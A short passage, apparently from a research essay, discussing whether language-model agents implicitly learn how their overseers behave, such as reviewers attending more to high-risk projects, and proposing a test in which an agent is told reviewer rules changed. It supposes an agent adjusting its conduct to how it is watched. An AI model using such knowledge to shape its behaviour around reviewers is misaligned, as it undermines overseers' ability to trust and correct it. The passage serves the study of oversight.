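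An agent may model its overseers even if the theorems don't prove that it does. Language models learn from text that describes actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that they can implicitly learn how environments respond to actions by predicting this text. The text includes accounts of audits, code reviews and security investigations. A model could learn from these that reviewers pay more attention to high-risk projects, even if no reviewer has ever affected its reward.

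Richens and Everitt note that language models score highly on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether they really reason causally. Testing a particular agent would be more informative than looking at its general capability. An investigator could tell the agent that reviewers had changed their rules, without explaining what this meant for its work, and see whether its choices changed appropriately. If they didn't, the agent might still have an accurate model of its overseers but fail to use it, like the taxi network that had a good map but lost track of its position.
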